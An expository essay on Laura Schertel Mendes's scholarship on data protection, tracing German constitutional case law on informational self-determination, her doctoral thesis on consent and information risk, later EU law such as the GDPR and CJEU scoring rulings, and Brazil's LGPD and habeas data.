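# Laura Schertel Mendes on data protection, consent and informational self-determination

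## The German right to informational self-determination and how Mendes reads it

Laura Schertel Mendes is a Brazilian jurist who works on data protection, the branch of law that governs what governments and companies may do with information about people. She studied law at the University of Brasília, took a master's degree there, and then a doctorate in private law at the Humboldt University of Berlin. In 2020, when Mendes's *Autodeterminação informativa* (2020) appeared, she was teaching civil law at the University of Brasília and at the Instituto Brasiliense de Direito Público, where she also directed a centre for law, internet and society. She helped to write the draft bill that became Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Law 13.709 of 2018, known as the LGPD. Article 2 of the LGPD lists a German idea among the law's foundations: informational self-determination, the right to decide in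 principle for oneself on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. Her main works are these:

- 2008: master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, on personal information in consumer society.
- 2014: a book in Portuguese on data protection and consumers.
- 2015: the doctoral thesis, in German, which she had defended in 2014. Its title translates as "Protection against information risks and the guarantee of meaningful consent".
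- 2018: *Habeas data e autodeterminação informativa* (2018), an article on the protection that Brazil's constitution gives to personal data.
- 2020: *Autodeterminação informativa*, a history of the German concept that grew out of the first chapter of the thesis.
- 2021: the *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a collective treatise that she co-edited.

Personal data are data from which someone can draw information about an identified or identifiable person. A tax file with a name on it contains personal data, and so does a form that gives an address but no name. Processing means doing anything with such data, including collecting, storing, combining, using and passing them on. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis that makes the processing lawful, such as consent, a contract or a statute. In constitutional law, the duty of protection (in German, *Schutzpflicht*) obliges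 the state to respect a fundamental right in its own conduct and to protect it against private parties, such as a landlord or an insurance company.

### From freedom of action to a private sphere

In her 2020 article, Mendes closely reads the Federal Constitutional Court's case law to trace how it has interpreted one provision of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Article 2(1) gives everyone the right to the free development of their personality, within the limits of other people's rights, the constitutional order and moral law, but it does not mention data. A history of judgments can establish where a concept came from, what problem the judges faced at each step and which older wording they reused. Finding out whether people in Germany actually control their data would require other evidence, about what offices and companies do with their files and what people know and choose.

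The line of cases begins with Elfes, a politician who attacked the federal government's policies on defence and reunification. When he applied to renew his passport, the authorities refused on grounds of state security. The Federal Constitutional Court (1957) ruled against him. It held that the constitutional freedom of movement covers only movement inside Germany, that leaving the country falls under Article 2(1), and that the Passport Act set a valid limit. But the court read Article 2(1) as protecting freedom of action in the broadest sense. It based this reading on the article's own limits. If the article protected only the moral core of a person, nobody could explain how developing that core might offend against moral law or the rights of others.

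Freedom of action protects what a person does, but it offers little protection against what others do with information about that person. Mendes, following the jurist Dieter Grimm, explains the next two decades of case law by this gap. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had derived a general right of personality from Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law, after a newspaper printed a lawyer's demand for a correction as though it were a reader's letter. The constitutional judges could have started from that right in Elfes, but they did not.

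The judges came closer in 1969, in a case about the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population. A woman who refused to answer its 60 questions was fined DM 100. The local court that heard her case had doubts about the questions on holiday and recreational travel and referred them to the Federal Constitutional Court. The *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) allowed the questions, but held that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue a person's entire personality, even for anonymous statistics, and that every citizen has an inviolable part of private life.

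A year later, the Constitutional Court applied this limit in the case of a disciplinary investigator who wanted to see the divorce files of the person under investigation. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm had approved their release. As Mendes recounts, the Constitutional Court reversed that decision because the contents belonged to the intimate sphere of both spouses, so outsiders could as a rule read them only if both agreed.

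The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 31 January 1973* (1973) concerned a secret tape recording. A couple had sold a building in Osnabrück. By the husband's account, the notary recorded a price of DM 425,000, and the buyer paid another DM 70,000 in cash to save tax. The recording, of a later conversation with the buyer, reached the police, who were investigating the buyer for tax evasion, fraud and forgery. The judges held that everyone may in principle determine who records their voice and who hears the recording. No public interest, however strong, can justify an intrusion into the core of private life. A business conversation about a price lies outside that core, where the state may intrude if an overriding public interest requires it and the intrusion is proportionate. The judges found no such interest here and reversed the order to use the tape.

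Critics thought these decisions rested on a theory by the jurist Heinrich Hubmann, who pictured personality as a set of concentric spheres. The intimate sphere is at the centre, and nobody may touch it. Around it is the private sphere, which the law protects but may also restrict, and outside that is the individual and social sphere, which has no protection. The outcome of a case depends on which sphere the information belongs to. Holiday trips fell outside the intimate sphere and a divorce file fell inside it, and the cases were decided accordingly. Mendes, relying on the legal scholar Marion Albers, thinks this comparison is overdone, because the court's approach was more complex and more attentive to function than Hubmann's scheme. The tape case supports her view, since the speaker won even though a quarrel over the price of a building is hardly intimate.

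Any scheme that sorts information by sphere still faces two objections. First, people differ in what they want to keep private. One person talks freely about a divorce while another hides where they spend the summer, so a single boundary drawn by a judge will be wrong for some people. Second, the sensitivity of data depends on how they are used. A home address is harmless on a parcel but dangerous if a violent former partner has it. If that is right, a court learns more from why data are collected and who receives them than from the label "intimate" or "private".

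### From the private sphere to self-determination

Three further cases, none of them about a database, moved the law away from spheres. In *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the DM 15,000 in damages that civil courts had awarded Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after an illustrated weekly printed an invented interview with her. The Civil Code allowed money for non-material harm only where a written provision expressly provided for it, and, according to a translation at the University of Texas School of Law, none did for injuries to personality. The Constitutional Court upheld the award anyway and accepted that courts may develop the law creatively. For Mendes, the case matters because the general right of personality now had constitutional rank, equal to that of press freedom, and because the judges' reasoning already included the idea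 of self-determination, although they still spoke of a private sphere.

Lebach, decided in June 1973, concerned a television docudrama about the killing of four soldiers at an ammunition depot. Lebach is the name of the place, though Mendes mistakes it for a victim's name in her summary. The complainant was serving six years as an accessory and expected release the following month. The film showed his photograph and used his name. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 June 1973* (1973) barred the broadcaster from showing the film, insofar as it named or portrayed him, until the main proceedings were over. News coverage of a serious crime generally takes precedence over the offender's interests, but a later film may not endanger his return to society.

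Mendes sees a change of perspective in this case because, in her view, it touched nothing private and concerned only a man's life in society. Her reading is slightly too simple, since the film portrayed the relationships among the three young men involved and the judges still wrote of an autonomous domain of private life. But they also recognised that everyone may in principle determine whether and how far others portray their life in public, and such a right no longer depends on which sphere the facts belong to.

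The clearest statement came in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*. Eppler, who led the Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg, objected to a model speech in which the rival Christian Democrats claimed he had said he wanted to test the economy's resilience. He denied having said it. The remark was neither private nor defamatory, but the judges held that a false attribution can violate the right of personality, because individuals should generally decide how they present themselves to others, "not just in relation to their private life". Eppler lost because the lower court had been unable to establish whether he had made the remark. Mendes writes that the court declared the complaint inadmissible, but the judges rejected it as unfounded. The error doesn't affect her argument, which rests on the court's reasoning rather than the outcome. After this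 judgment, the right of personality had no fixed content, and the court could extend it to dangers that nobody had yet foreseen.

### The census judgment of 1983

The phrase "informational self-determination" came from scholars. BvD (2023), the German association of data protection officers, traces it to a 1971 opinion that Wilhelm Steinmüller and five colleagues wrote for the Federal Ministry of the Interior on the shape of a future data protection law. They proposed giving up what they called the "useless private sphere" and starting from information and the stages of its processing. From Article 2(1) they derived a right of citizens to decide what information about themselves they give to whom and under what circumstances, and they proposed judging each stage of government processing by that right.

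The court used it twelve years later, in a case about a statute of March 1982. The statute ordered a full count of the population, with compulsory questions on occupation, housing and workplaces and a fine for anyone who refused to answer. It also let authorities reuse the answers for other purposes. Germany already had federal and state data protection laws and dozens of supervisory authorities, but they had not prevented the statute from passing. In her 2018 article, Mendes concludes that an ordinary data protection law cannot protect citizens from the legislature itself, and she applies this conclusion to Brazil.

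In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that automatic processing lets an authority keep personal data indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with data from elsewhere into a more or less complete profile, while the person concerned has no sufficient control over its accuracy or use. People who cannot tell what others know about them will change their behaviour. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home. This harms both the individual and a democracy that depends on people taking part. The court concluded that Article 2(1), read together with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1), protects everyone against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their personal data, and gives them the authority to decide in principle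 on disclosure and use.

"In principle" carries weight. The judges denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, because personal information also mirrors social reality and people live in communication with others. The state may limit the right, on these conditions:

- an overriding public interest requires the limit;
- a statute sets out its preconditions and scope clearly enough for citizens to recognise them;
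- the limit is proportionate, so that it goes no further than the public interest demands;
- the legislature provides organisational and procedural safeguards.

When an authority wants data about named individuals for its own tasks, the legislature must also define the purpose precisely beforehand, and nobody may stockpile such data for purposes not yet defined. This rule is too strict for statistics, because planners do not know in advance which questions they will need to answer. For statistical data, the judges therefore called for confidentiality, anonymisation as early as possible, and deletion of the details that identify a respondent.

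Measured against this, most of the census survived.

| Provision of the census statute | What it provided for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| § 2 nos. 1 to 7, §§ 3 to 5 | Compulsory questions on people, homes and workplaces | Upheld, with further safeguards required |
| § 9(1) | Comparing answers with the civil registers and correcting the registers | Void |
| § 9(2) | Passing individual data, without names, to federal and state authorities and other bodies | Void |
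| § 9(3) | Passing individual data, without names, to municipalities for planning and environmental protection | Void |
| § 9(4) | Passing individual data, without names and addresses, to public officials for scientific purposes | Upheld |

The judges struck down the register comparison because it mixed statistics with administration, so citizens could not foresee who would use their answers and for what. They struck down the rules on transfer because the purpose was unclear, and because removing a name does little to hide a person when the rest of the record remains. Mendes describes the rule on science, which the judges upheld, as covering anonymised data, but the statute required only that names and addresses be absent, and the judges still called the data personal. They also demanded other safeguards, including written notice to citizens of their rights and a ban on sending census officials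 into their own neighbourhoods.

Mendes reads the new right as protecting a power to decide, having no fixed content, and applying to any data that relate to a person, whether intimate or not. She stresses continuity, arguing that the judges needed a new concept for automatic processing but placed it within the existing right of personality. In *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, a separate history of the same case law, Garnett emphasizes the break more, arguing that the court could reach its formula only by redefining earlier concepts of personality.

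In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed a survey to ask who in the household had travelled for five days or more, when and for how long, where to, by what transport and in what kind of accommodation. It reasoned that such trips are conduct in the outside world and not secret by nature. One of the possible answers was a stay in a sanatorium. A report of three weeks there is trivial in a table of national travel habits, but the same answer suggests an illness when someone matches it with an employer's list of absences. For this reason, the court held in 1983 that under automatic processing it would "no longer" assume "that any data is insignificant", and that a judge must ask what purposes the data serve and what someone could link them with.

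The holiday questions in the 1969 case might well have been upheld under the 1983 judgment too, if they were for purely statistical use and the safeguards were in place. Mendes contrasts the two decisions as private sphere against self-determination, but her summary omits that the 1969 judges also relied on anonymity. The 1983 judges cited them with approval. Practice did change, however. The authorities held no microcensus in 1983 or 1984 in view of the judgment, according to a government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung einer Repräsentativstatistik über die Bevölkerung* (1985). By 1987, answering the holiday questions was voluntary, according to the official leaflet for respondents, *Mikrozensus 1987* (1987). The timing is consistent with the judgment having affected those questions, but does not prove that it did.

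### Private parties and a tension inside the judgment

The census dispute was between citizens and the state, and at first few lawyers thought of applying the new right between private parties. Mendes traces how it was extended to them in two later cases. In 1991 the Constitutional Court ruled for a tenant who had not told his landlord that he was under legal guardianship. The Court held that having to reveal this could stigmatize him and leave him unable to rent a home, and that the lower court should have weighed that risk when it applied tenancy law.

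The other case concerned a woman who had life insurance with additional cover for occupational disability. When she claimed, the insurer asked her to release doctors, hospitals, other insurers, public offices and employers from confidentiality, all at once. She struck out the clause and offered to authorise each inquiry separately. The insurer refused, and every lower court sided with it, but the constitutional court disagreed. It held that where one party is strong enough to dictate the terms of a contract, the state must make sure that the other can effectively protect her own information, and may not refuse her help because she appears to have disclosed it voluntarily. The insurer had to offer an alternative, though it could pass on the extra cost if this did not deter people from using it. In 2012 the data protection authorities and the insurers' association published a model declaration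 that lets customers choose between a general release and a decision case by case. Mendes concludes that the state's duty of protection covers consent that is only apparent, as well as snooping by outsiders.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a right to decide for oneself, and Mendes traces the difficulty to two strands in the census judgment. The first is about control. The person decides, and a court asks the formal questions of whether the data relate to a person and whether that person agreed. This spares judges from guessing what is intimate, although, as she observes, they have to guess again when they decide whether some public interest is overriding. The second strand is about risk. The judges recognised the right because profiles and uncertainty threaten people's freedom, and such a threat may call for limits on the use of data whatever the person has decided. The two strands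 can conflict because people may agree to uses that will hurt them or object to uses that would hurt nobody.

Mendes takes the point from Otto Mallmann, a German writer on data protection in the 1970s, who argued that neither the person concerned nor those who want the information should alone decide whether it may be shared. Other scholars go further and reject any right to control data. In the insurance case, a test based only on control would have favoured the company, since the customer had signed a contract that required the release. The judges looked instead at what she stood to lose and whether she had any real choice. Mendes wrote her doctoral thesis on the conflict between control and risk.

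## The doctoral thesis on consent and information risks

De Gruyter published Mendes's thesis as *Schutz vor Informationsrisiken und Gewährleistung einer gehaltvollen Zustimmung* (2015). It covers how private parties such as banks, insurers and websites handle personal data. According to the publisher's summary, Mendes looks for ways to comply with German and European law that preserve individual autonomy, and she questions whether data protection in private law still rests on its original procedural structure. A company can satisfy a procedural rule by taking the right steps, such as informing a customer and obtaining her signature, even if she did not understand the form or the later use of her data is unfair. Mendes wants to keep consent but ensure that people understand what they agree to and have a real choice. She also wants to add legal limits where the use of data is especially risky.

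In her thesis, Mendes analyses legal doctrine. By comparing statutes, judgments and commentaries, she can show where the rules defeat their own purpose or leave a gap. This method does not measure how many people sign forms they do not understand, or how many lose a loan because of wrong data.

### From a power over data to protection against danger

Since the census judgment, German lawyers have usually treated each step of data processing, such as collecting or storing an address, as a separate intrusion that needs either consent or a statute. Marion Albers, in a chapter of *Reloading Data Protection*, edited by Gutwirth, Leenes and De Hert (2014), objects that this treats data like property. In her view, data carry no fixed meaning, and information arises only when someone interprets them using other knowledge. If a record shows that a man has moved house three times in two years, a removal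 firm sees a good customer, while a lender may see an unreliable one. The man cannot own the lender's conclusion, because the lender produced part of it.

Albers therefore thinks that control over data would be the wrong aim even if it were feasible. Harm usually comes from a decision based on information, and the law has to examine that decision. She adds that people sometimes want an office to have more data about them so that it decides correctly, and a right to withhold data does not help with that.

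Other German scholars had made related criticisms. Hans Peter Bull, the first federal data protection commissioner, asked in a book title whether informational self-determination was a vision or an illusion. Mendes cites him and Hans-Heinrich Trute as critics of how lawyers tie self-determination to the fear of opaque processing. Gabriele Britz, later a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, argued that the right mainly serves other freedoms, which the misuse of information can endanger.

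Mendes accepts much of this but keeps the right to informational self-determination. She proposes to shift it from a power to control data towards protection that depends on the degree of danger, drawing on two later decisions of the Constitutional Court.

Mendes recounts a 2006 insurance case in which the judges considered the circumstances in which the customer signed as well as the signature itself. They doubted that a customer acts voluntarily when the service is very important to her and her only alternative is to go without it.

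The other decision, of February 2008, concerned a law in North Rhine-Westphalia that let the state's domestic intelligence agency secretly search computers over the internet. The court struck down the power and recognised a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. An agency that breaks into a laptop can see years of letters, photographs and searches at once instead of collecting data piece by piece, and the owner has no chance to decide about any of them. The judges therefore protected the owner's trust in the computer itself. They allowed secret access only where facts point to a concrete danger to an interest as important as life or liberty, and in principle only with a judge's order.

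The 2006 decision supports Mendes better than the 2008 one because it concerned a private contract and the judges applied informational self-determination directly. The 2008 case was against the state, and the court created a new right because it found informational self-determination too narrow. That shows the limits of deciding about data item by item, but not that the judges had changed their reading of the older right.

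### Three faults in private law

When Mendes wrote, German law and the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 both required a company to have either consent or a statutory permission before it processed personal data. She finds three faults in how this worked:

- Consent carries too much weight, because an agreement can make lawful almost anything that the statute would otherwise forbid.
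- Courts and authorities hardly check whether the agreement had any substance.
- The law neglects information risk, the danger that someone will later use the data, or base a decision on them, to the person's disadvantage.

Mendes returned to these problems six years after the defence in *Proteção de dados para além do consentimento* (2020), an article written with Gabriel Fonseca, an adviser at Brazil's Supreme Court. They explain why consent so often fails. Many users do not read privacy policies, and those who do often cannot follow them. More information may make this worse by overloading readers, and the layout of a choice can influence the answer. Many services also exclude anyone who does not consent, and people excluded from a social network can lose contact with friends. Even a careful reader with a real choice would face the problem of aggregation, which the census judges had already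 seen. A company can combine age, height and place of work to rank a person for a job or a loan. When the data are collected, the user cannot know which firms will do this, or with what other data.

Empirical studies support the doubts about the substance of consent. Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent pop-ups from the five most popular suppliers on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimal conditions that the researchers took from European law: no boxes ticked in advance, an explicit act of consent, and refusal as easy as acceptance. In a further experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with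 more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if sites asked separately for each purpose and left every box empty, fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies.

If moving one button changes the answers of a fifth of users, many of those answers are weak evidence of what the users want. The studies don't show how far this is also true of a mortgage or an insurance policy, where people may take more care. Because they measured clicks and not later harm, they are evidence for the first two faults but not for the neglect of information risk. They also give some support to those who would simply repair consent, since better design clearly made a difference.

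Mendes and Fonseca place their proposal within what the German jurist Claus-Wilhelm Canaris called the "materialisation" of private law, its shift during the twentieth century from the formal freedom to sign a contract towards the real conditions under which people sign. Judges can already examine these conditions by asking whether someone agreed by mistake or under pressure, whether the stronger party abused its power, and whether it acted in good faith. Mendes and Fonseca cite the thesis for applying these tests to data protection and for the idea that the law may limit consent itself, but they do not conclude that consent is useless or that the state should decide in people's place.

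The thesis arguably makes too much of consent. Albers, writing about the constitutional right, notes that a statutory basis matters more than consent in theory and in practice. In private dealings, too, a bank that records a monthly repayment relies on the loan contract and does not need the borrower's consent. Mendes's criticism is strongest where a company wants more data than the contract requires, such as browsing data for advertising.

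### The two-stage model

Mendes's own proposal separates ordinary from dangerous processing. At the first stage, broad legal bases permit ordinary processing, as long as the data stay in their context and the person keeps some influence over them. Mendes and Fonseca illustrate context with an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: patients expect a doctor to send their results to another specialist for a better diagnosis, but not to sell them. At the second stage, where the risk is higher, specific limits apply, both procedural ones and ones on the substance of what a company may do.

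The thesis applies this to two situations. One is online tracking, which Mendes sees as a threat to the freedom to inform oneself and to communicate. As with the census, people who feel watched may change their behaviour, for example by avoiding a page about an illness. Mendes argues from the state's duty of protection that the state should set minimum standards to secure the conditions on which these freedoms depend. The European Union has since enacted such a rule. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 forbids online platforms to target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, even if the user consents.

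In the other situation, a private party bases a decision on information about someone, at a time when companies can analyse very large datasets. The dangers are that the person cannot see how the company decided, that the data are wrong, and that the company discriminates. Mendes's remedy is a set of objective criteria for fair decision-making.

Suppose a woman applies online for an €8,000 car loan under a rule that requires only her consent to the use of her data. The bank's form has a single box that she must tick to continue, so she ticks it. This allows the bank to fetch her file from a credit bureau, buy records of her browsing from an advertising firm and use all of it for "risk assessment". The bank's software gives her a low score, partly because she once read about debt advice on behalf of her brother. The bank refuses the loan, and she never finds out why. If she later complains,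 a judge asks only whether the data relate to her and whether she agreed, so the bank wins.

Under the two-stage model, the bank would not need the applicant's consent to use her income and existing debts, because it cannot judge the application without them. A broad legal basis would cover those data for the purpose of the loan, and she could see and correct them. Her browsing records are outside that context, so the bank would have to ask for them separately, and her agreement would be meaningful only if she could refuse and still have her application considered. The scoring belongs to the second stage because it can harm her regardless of what she has agreed to. There the bank might have to prove that each factor predicts default, tell her which factors counted against her and let an employee review the result. The model would still allow the bank to refuse her if her income is too low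 to repay the loan.

German law already contained one criterion of this kind. The introduction to *Schutz vor Informationsrisiken* mentions an amendment on scoring that took effect in 2010. The amendment required a scientifically recognised statistical method showing that the data mattered for the prediction, and it forbade scores based on addresses alone.

Mendes's model gives companies less certainty than a consent rule does. Under a consent rule, the bank knows it may use the data as soon as the customer clicks to agree, whereas under Mendes's model someone must first decide which risks count as heightened. A fixed list of such risks soon goes out of date, and a general clause leaves companies unsure what is allowed until a court rules. Mendes and Fonseca concede that tests of context leave more room for subjective judgement, but they accept this because technology changes too fast for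 rigid rules to keep up.

### What European law adopted

While Mendes was writing, the European Union was negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The thesis discusses the European Commission's draft of January 2012. On three points that matter to her argument, the draft and the final text compare as follows:

| Point | Draft of 2012 | GDPR as enacted in 2016 |
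|---|---|---|
| Imbalance of power | Article 7(4): consent is no legal basis where there is a significant imbalance between the person and the company | Only recital 43 mentions a "clear imbalance"; Article 7(4) makes it relevant whether a contract depends on consent to unnecessary processing |
| Automated decisions | Article 20: a right not to be subject to significant measures based solely on automated profiling, with exceptions for contract, statute and consent | Article 22: a similar right with similar exceptions; consent must be explicit, and in cases of contract or consent the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision |
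| Protection by design | Article 23: a duty on companies, with power for the Commission to set technical standards | Article 25: the duty remains, but the Commission's power is gone |

A recital is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does, so the final text is weaker than the draft on imbalance of power. The Court of Justice of the European Union later restored part of the protection. In July 2023, in a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, it held that a company's dominant position does not in itself make consent invalid but is an important factor. Users must be able to refuse processing that the contract does not require and still use the service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing. The German judges had reached much the same solution for the insurance customer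 in 2006.

Article 35 of the GDPR also resembles Mendes's second stage. It requires a company to assess the impact of its processing in advance when that processing is likely to create a high risk for people's rights. Mendes and Fonseca welcome this because it moves work from the user to the company. But the company judges its own risks and has a reason to find them low. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Gestaltungsmöglichkeiten jenseits der Ermächtigung des Individuums*, Karaboga observes that the GDPR aimed to empower the individual and that more and more people doubt this approach. He instead proposes an impact assessment involving several groups of stakeholders. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities altogether. An expert report for Germany's consumer federation, vzbv (2019), proposes grading the rules by risk even for private individuals and keeping the full exemption only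 where the risk is low.

For the loan applicant, the most important development is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and shops. Someone who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because only the bank would have to explain the decision, and it would not know how the score was calculated.

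In February 2025 the Court went further in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the credit bureau invokes a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

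Both rulings fit Mendes's view that legal protection should extend to the decision in which information does harm, but they do not amount to her second stage. A company may still rely on a customer's explicit consent to an automated decision, which brings back the problem of the single box, although the customer can then ask for a human review. The GDPR's articles also contain no general test of a score's quality; the call for appropriate statistical procedures is in recital 71.

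In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make automated lending easier to justify. But it would tighten the rules on tracking. Users could refuse cookies with one click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months.

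### The case for more bargaining

Andreas Sattler, a German specialist in private law, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tension. In *Informationelle Privatautonomie*, Sattler (2022) argues that the GDPR is heading for conflict with contract law and economic reality. He says its makers largely ignored that personalised advertising pays for search engines and social networks, and that celebrities sell the use of their names and faces. He would read the statutory permissions narrowly and make consent the centre of a European law of data contracts. Dominant "gatekeepers" would face strict conditions, while other companies and their customers would have more freedom to trade data for services. Standard labels, a privacy score and a control panel for managing consents would help customers.

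Mendes would rely less on consent than Sattler would. She wants broad permissions for ordinary processing and firm limits on risky uses, while he wants narrow permissions and flexible consent. His position has advantages for people who want to sell their data. A model who licenses her photographs can offer licensees little security if she may withdraw consent at any time. Sattler also regards free withdrawal and a strict ban on tying services to consent as barriers for new companies.

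The thesis gives two answers to this. First, limiting the strict rules to dominant companies would miss people like the customer in the 2006 case, who had no real alternative to the clause even though her insurer was one of many on the market. Second, Sattler himself compares the trade in personal data to a market for lemons, in which customers cannot judge the quality of what they are offered. Labels and scores can show them how a company handles data today, but not what a lender will conclude from the same data in five years. A limit on the lender's decision protects them better against that risk than a fairer bargain at the start.

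Mendes's argument is weaker when a person understands the deal, has other options and still wants the money. A limit that also binds such a person can be justified if these deals often end badly or harm other people. Whether they do is a factual question that neither her legal analysis nor the experiments with cookie notices can settle.

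## Consumer data and a constitutional right in Brazil

Seven years before the thesis came out, Mendes argued in her master's dissertation, *Transparência e privacidade* (2008), that the misuse of personal data harms whole groups. The dissertation deals with companies that collect data about their customers. At the time, she worked in the consumer protection department of Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

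In 2014 she published a book on the same subject, *Privacidade, proteção de dados e defesa do consumidor*, with a subtitle describing it as an outline of "a new fundamental right". She had already urged Brazilian lawyers in her dissertation to treat data protection as a separate fundamental right, so the book probably grew out of it. But the book must contain newer material, because Mendes refers readers to it in her 2018 article for an analysis of Brazil's sector-specific data rules. Congress passed several of those after 2008, including laws of 2011 on credit records and on access to public information.

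### Equality as well as liberty

In the dissertation, Mendes starts with why companies gather data. Facing a mass of anonymous customers, they use it to divide the market into segments, lower their risks and aim their advertising. In the 1970s people had feared one gigantic state database. By 2008, she writes, the problem was instead thousands of private databases that their owners could easily link. Consumers are the weaker party because they can hardly follow where their data go, and Mendes thinks the market makes this weakness worse. That is plausible, since shoppers can't compare how companies use their data the way they compare prices.

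Her examples are supermarkets that discriminate by postcode and health plans that use patients' genetic data. A supermarket that treats customers from a poor district worse is judging each of them by their neighbours, without using any secret information. Mendes concludes that data protection has its roots in privacy but reaches beyond it, and that lawyers also need to talk about equality, social mobility, merit and who should bear which risks.

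The health plan example shows that consent does not solve the problem, because people's free choices can together leave others worse off. If a plan offers a discount for a good genetic test, healthy people will gladly hand over their results. The plan can then assume that anyone who refuses has something to hide, and charge them more.

Equality is also difficult to use as a standard, because some distinctions are fair. A shop may need a customer's postcode to work out a delivery charge, and insurance depends on distinguishing between risks. Someone has to decide which distinctions are wrong, and legislators could do that in a discrimination law that doesn't mention data. But data protection helps at an earlier stage, because a customer who can find out what data a company holds about her, and why, is more likely to discover that it discriminated.

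This kind of harm is also spread across many people in small amounts. A customer who pays a little too much each week may never notice, and would not go to court over it if she did. Mendes therefore wants collective legal protection as well as individual rights, and a public body that treats data protection as a field of policy.

Brazil had no general data protection law in 2008, so Mendes read several existing laws together. Brazilian lawyers call this a "dialogue of sources", an idea that Claudia Lima Marques, one of her examiners, had taken from the German jurist Erik Jayme. Suppose a private credit bureau lists a woman as owing a bill that she has paid. The 1988 Constitution provides an action called habeas data, which lets people see and correct data about themselves in databases of government bodies or "of a public character", but it does not define that phrase. The Consumer Defence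 Code of 1990 gives consumers access to their files and classes consumer databases as public. Together, the two texts let the woman bring habeas data against the bureau. The method works less well when laws conflict, and it does little for someone outside a consumer relationship, such as a job applicant.

Mendes ended by calling for a general law. The Ministry of Justice put a draft out for public consultation in 2010 and a revised one in 2015. The government sent a bill to Congress in 2016, and the president signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018. Her work on the ministry's draft is her most direct influence on Brazilian law, but many people worked on the text over those eight years, so her involvement doesn't show that she wrote any particular article of the law.

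### Gaps in the 1988 Constitution

In her 2018 article, Mendes argues that the LGPD cannot protect people from Congress. She imagines a law that lets the government feed data on race into an algorithm for finding tax debtors. The LGPD requires a legal basis for processing, and the new law would supply one. Only a constitutional right could stop it, so she looks for such a right in the Constitution.

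Two provisions of Article 5 of Brazil's Constitution seem to offer constitutional protection for personal data. Item X protects intimacy, private life, honour and image, and Item XII protects the secrecy of correspondence and of telegraphic, data and telephone communications. Mendes tests them against cases in which the use of data damages some other right.

| Data and their use | Harm | Why items X and XII do not help, according to Mendes |
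|---|---|---|
| Records of race or origin, for profiling | Unequal treatment | Such facts are hardly intimate, and nobody intercepted a message |
| A list of workers who have sued an employer | Refusal of a job | Lawsuits are generally public |
| A genetic test for job applicants | Refusal of a job | The test fits neither provision |
| A mistaken entry on a list of terrorists | A ban from flights | Suspicion of a crime is not a private matter |
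| A film of people at a public meeting | Fear of attending | The meeting took place in the open |

The genetic test is the weakest example, because genes reveal illnesses and family ties, and a judge could easily call them intimate. The other examples also show why more secrecy would be the wrong remedy. Court records should stay open, but employers should not be able to use them to blacklist people. Mendes therefore wants rules on how information flows and how people use it.

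An older reading of item XII was an obstacle to her argument. In 1992 the jurist Tercio Sampaio Ferraz Junior argued from its grammar that the item protects the communication of data, not the data themselves. On this reading, a company that keeps a list of people with unfavourable remarks and sends it privately to a business partner does not breach secrecy, but an outsider who intercepts the transmission does. The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's supreme and constitutional court, took the same view in 2006, in a case where investigators had used a court order to seize the equipment that held the data. Justice Gilmar Mendes followed this view in a 2012 judgment.

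Mendes replies that, even if Ferraz is right about item XII, neither he nor the STF had asked whether another provision protects data that identify and describe a person. This reply was shrewd because it allowed the court to accept a right to data protection without overruling itself.

### From a remedy to a right

She finds the missing provision in habeas data. This action was created during Brazil's return to democracy to open the dictatorship's files, but it had achieved little since. The STF had made it hard to use by requiring applicants to show that they had a sufficient interest and had first tried the administrative route. Luís Roberto Barroso, who later joined the court, had called it merely symbolic.

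That began to change with RE 673.707, which the STF decided in June 2015, although Mendes dates it to 2017. A company wanted to see what the federal tax authority's system recorded about its payments. The regional court had refused, saying that the information was complex and costly to produce and that the register was not public. The STF allowed the claim. Justice Luiz Fux, who wrote the leading opinion, held that habeas data covers records in the broadest sense, including everything that directly or indirectly concerns the applicant. Gilmar Mendes added that the case might revive habeas data, and pointed to scholars who were already writing about a fundamental right to informational self-determination.

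Mendes's main inference from this is that if the Constitution gives people a procedure for seeing and correcting their data, it is logical to suppose that there is a substantive right the procedure serves. On this view, habeas data and informational self-determination are "two sides of the same coin", as her title puts it.

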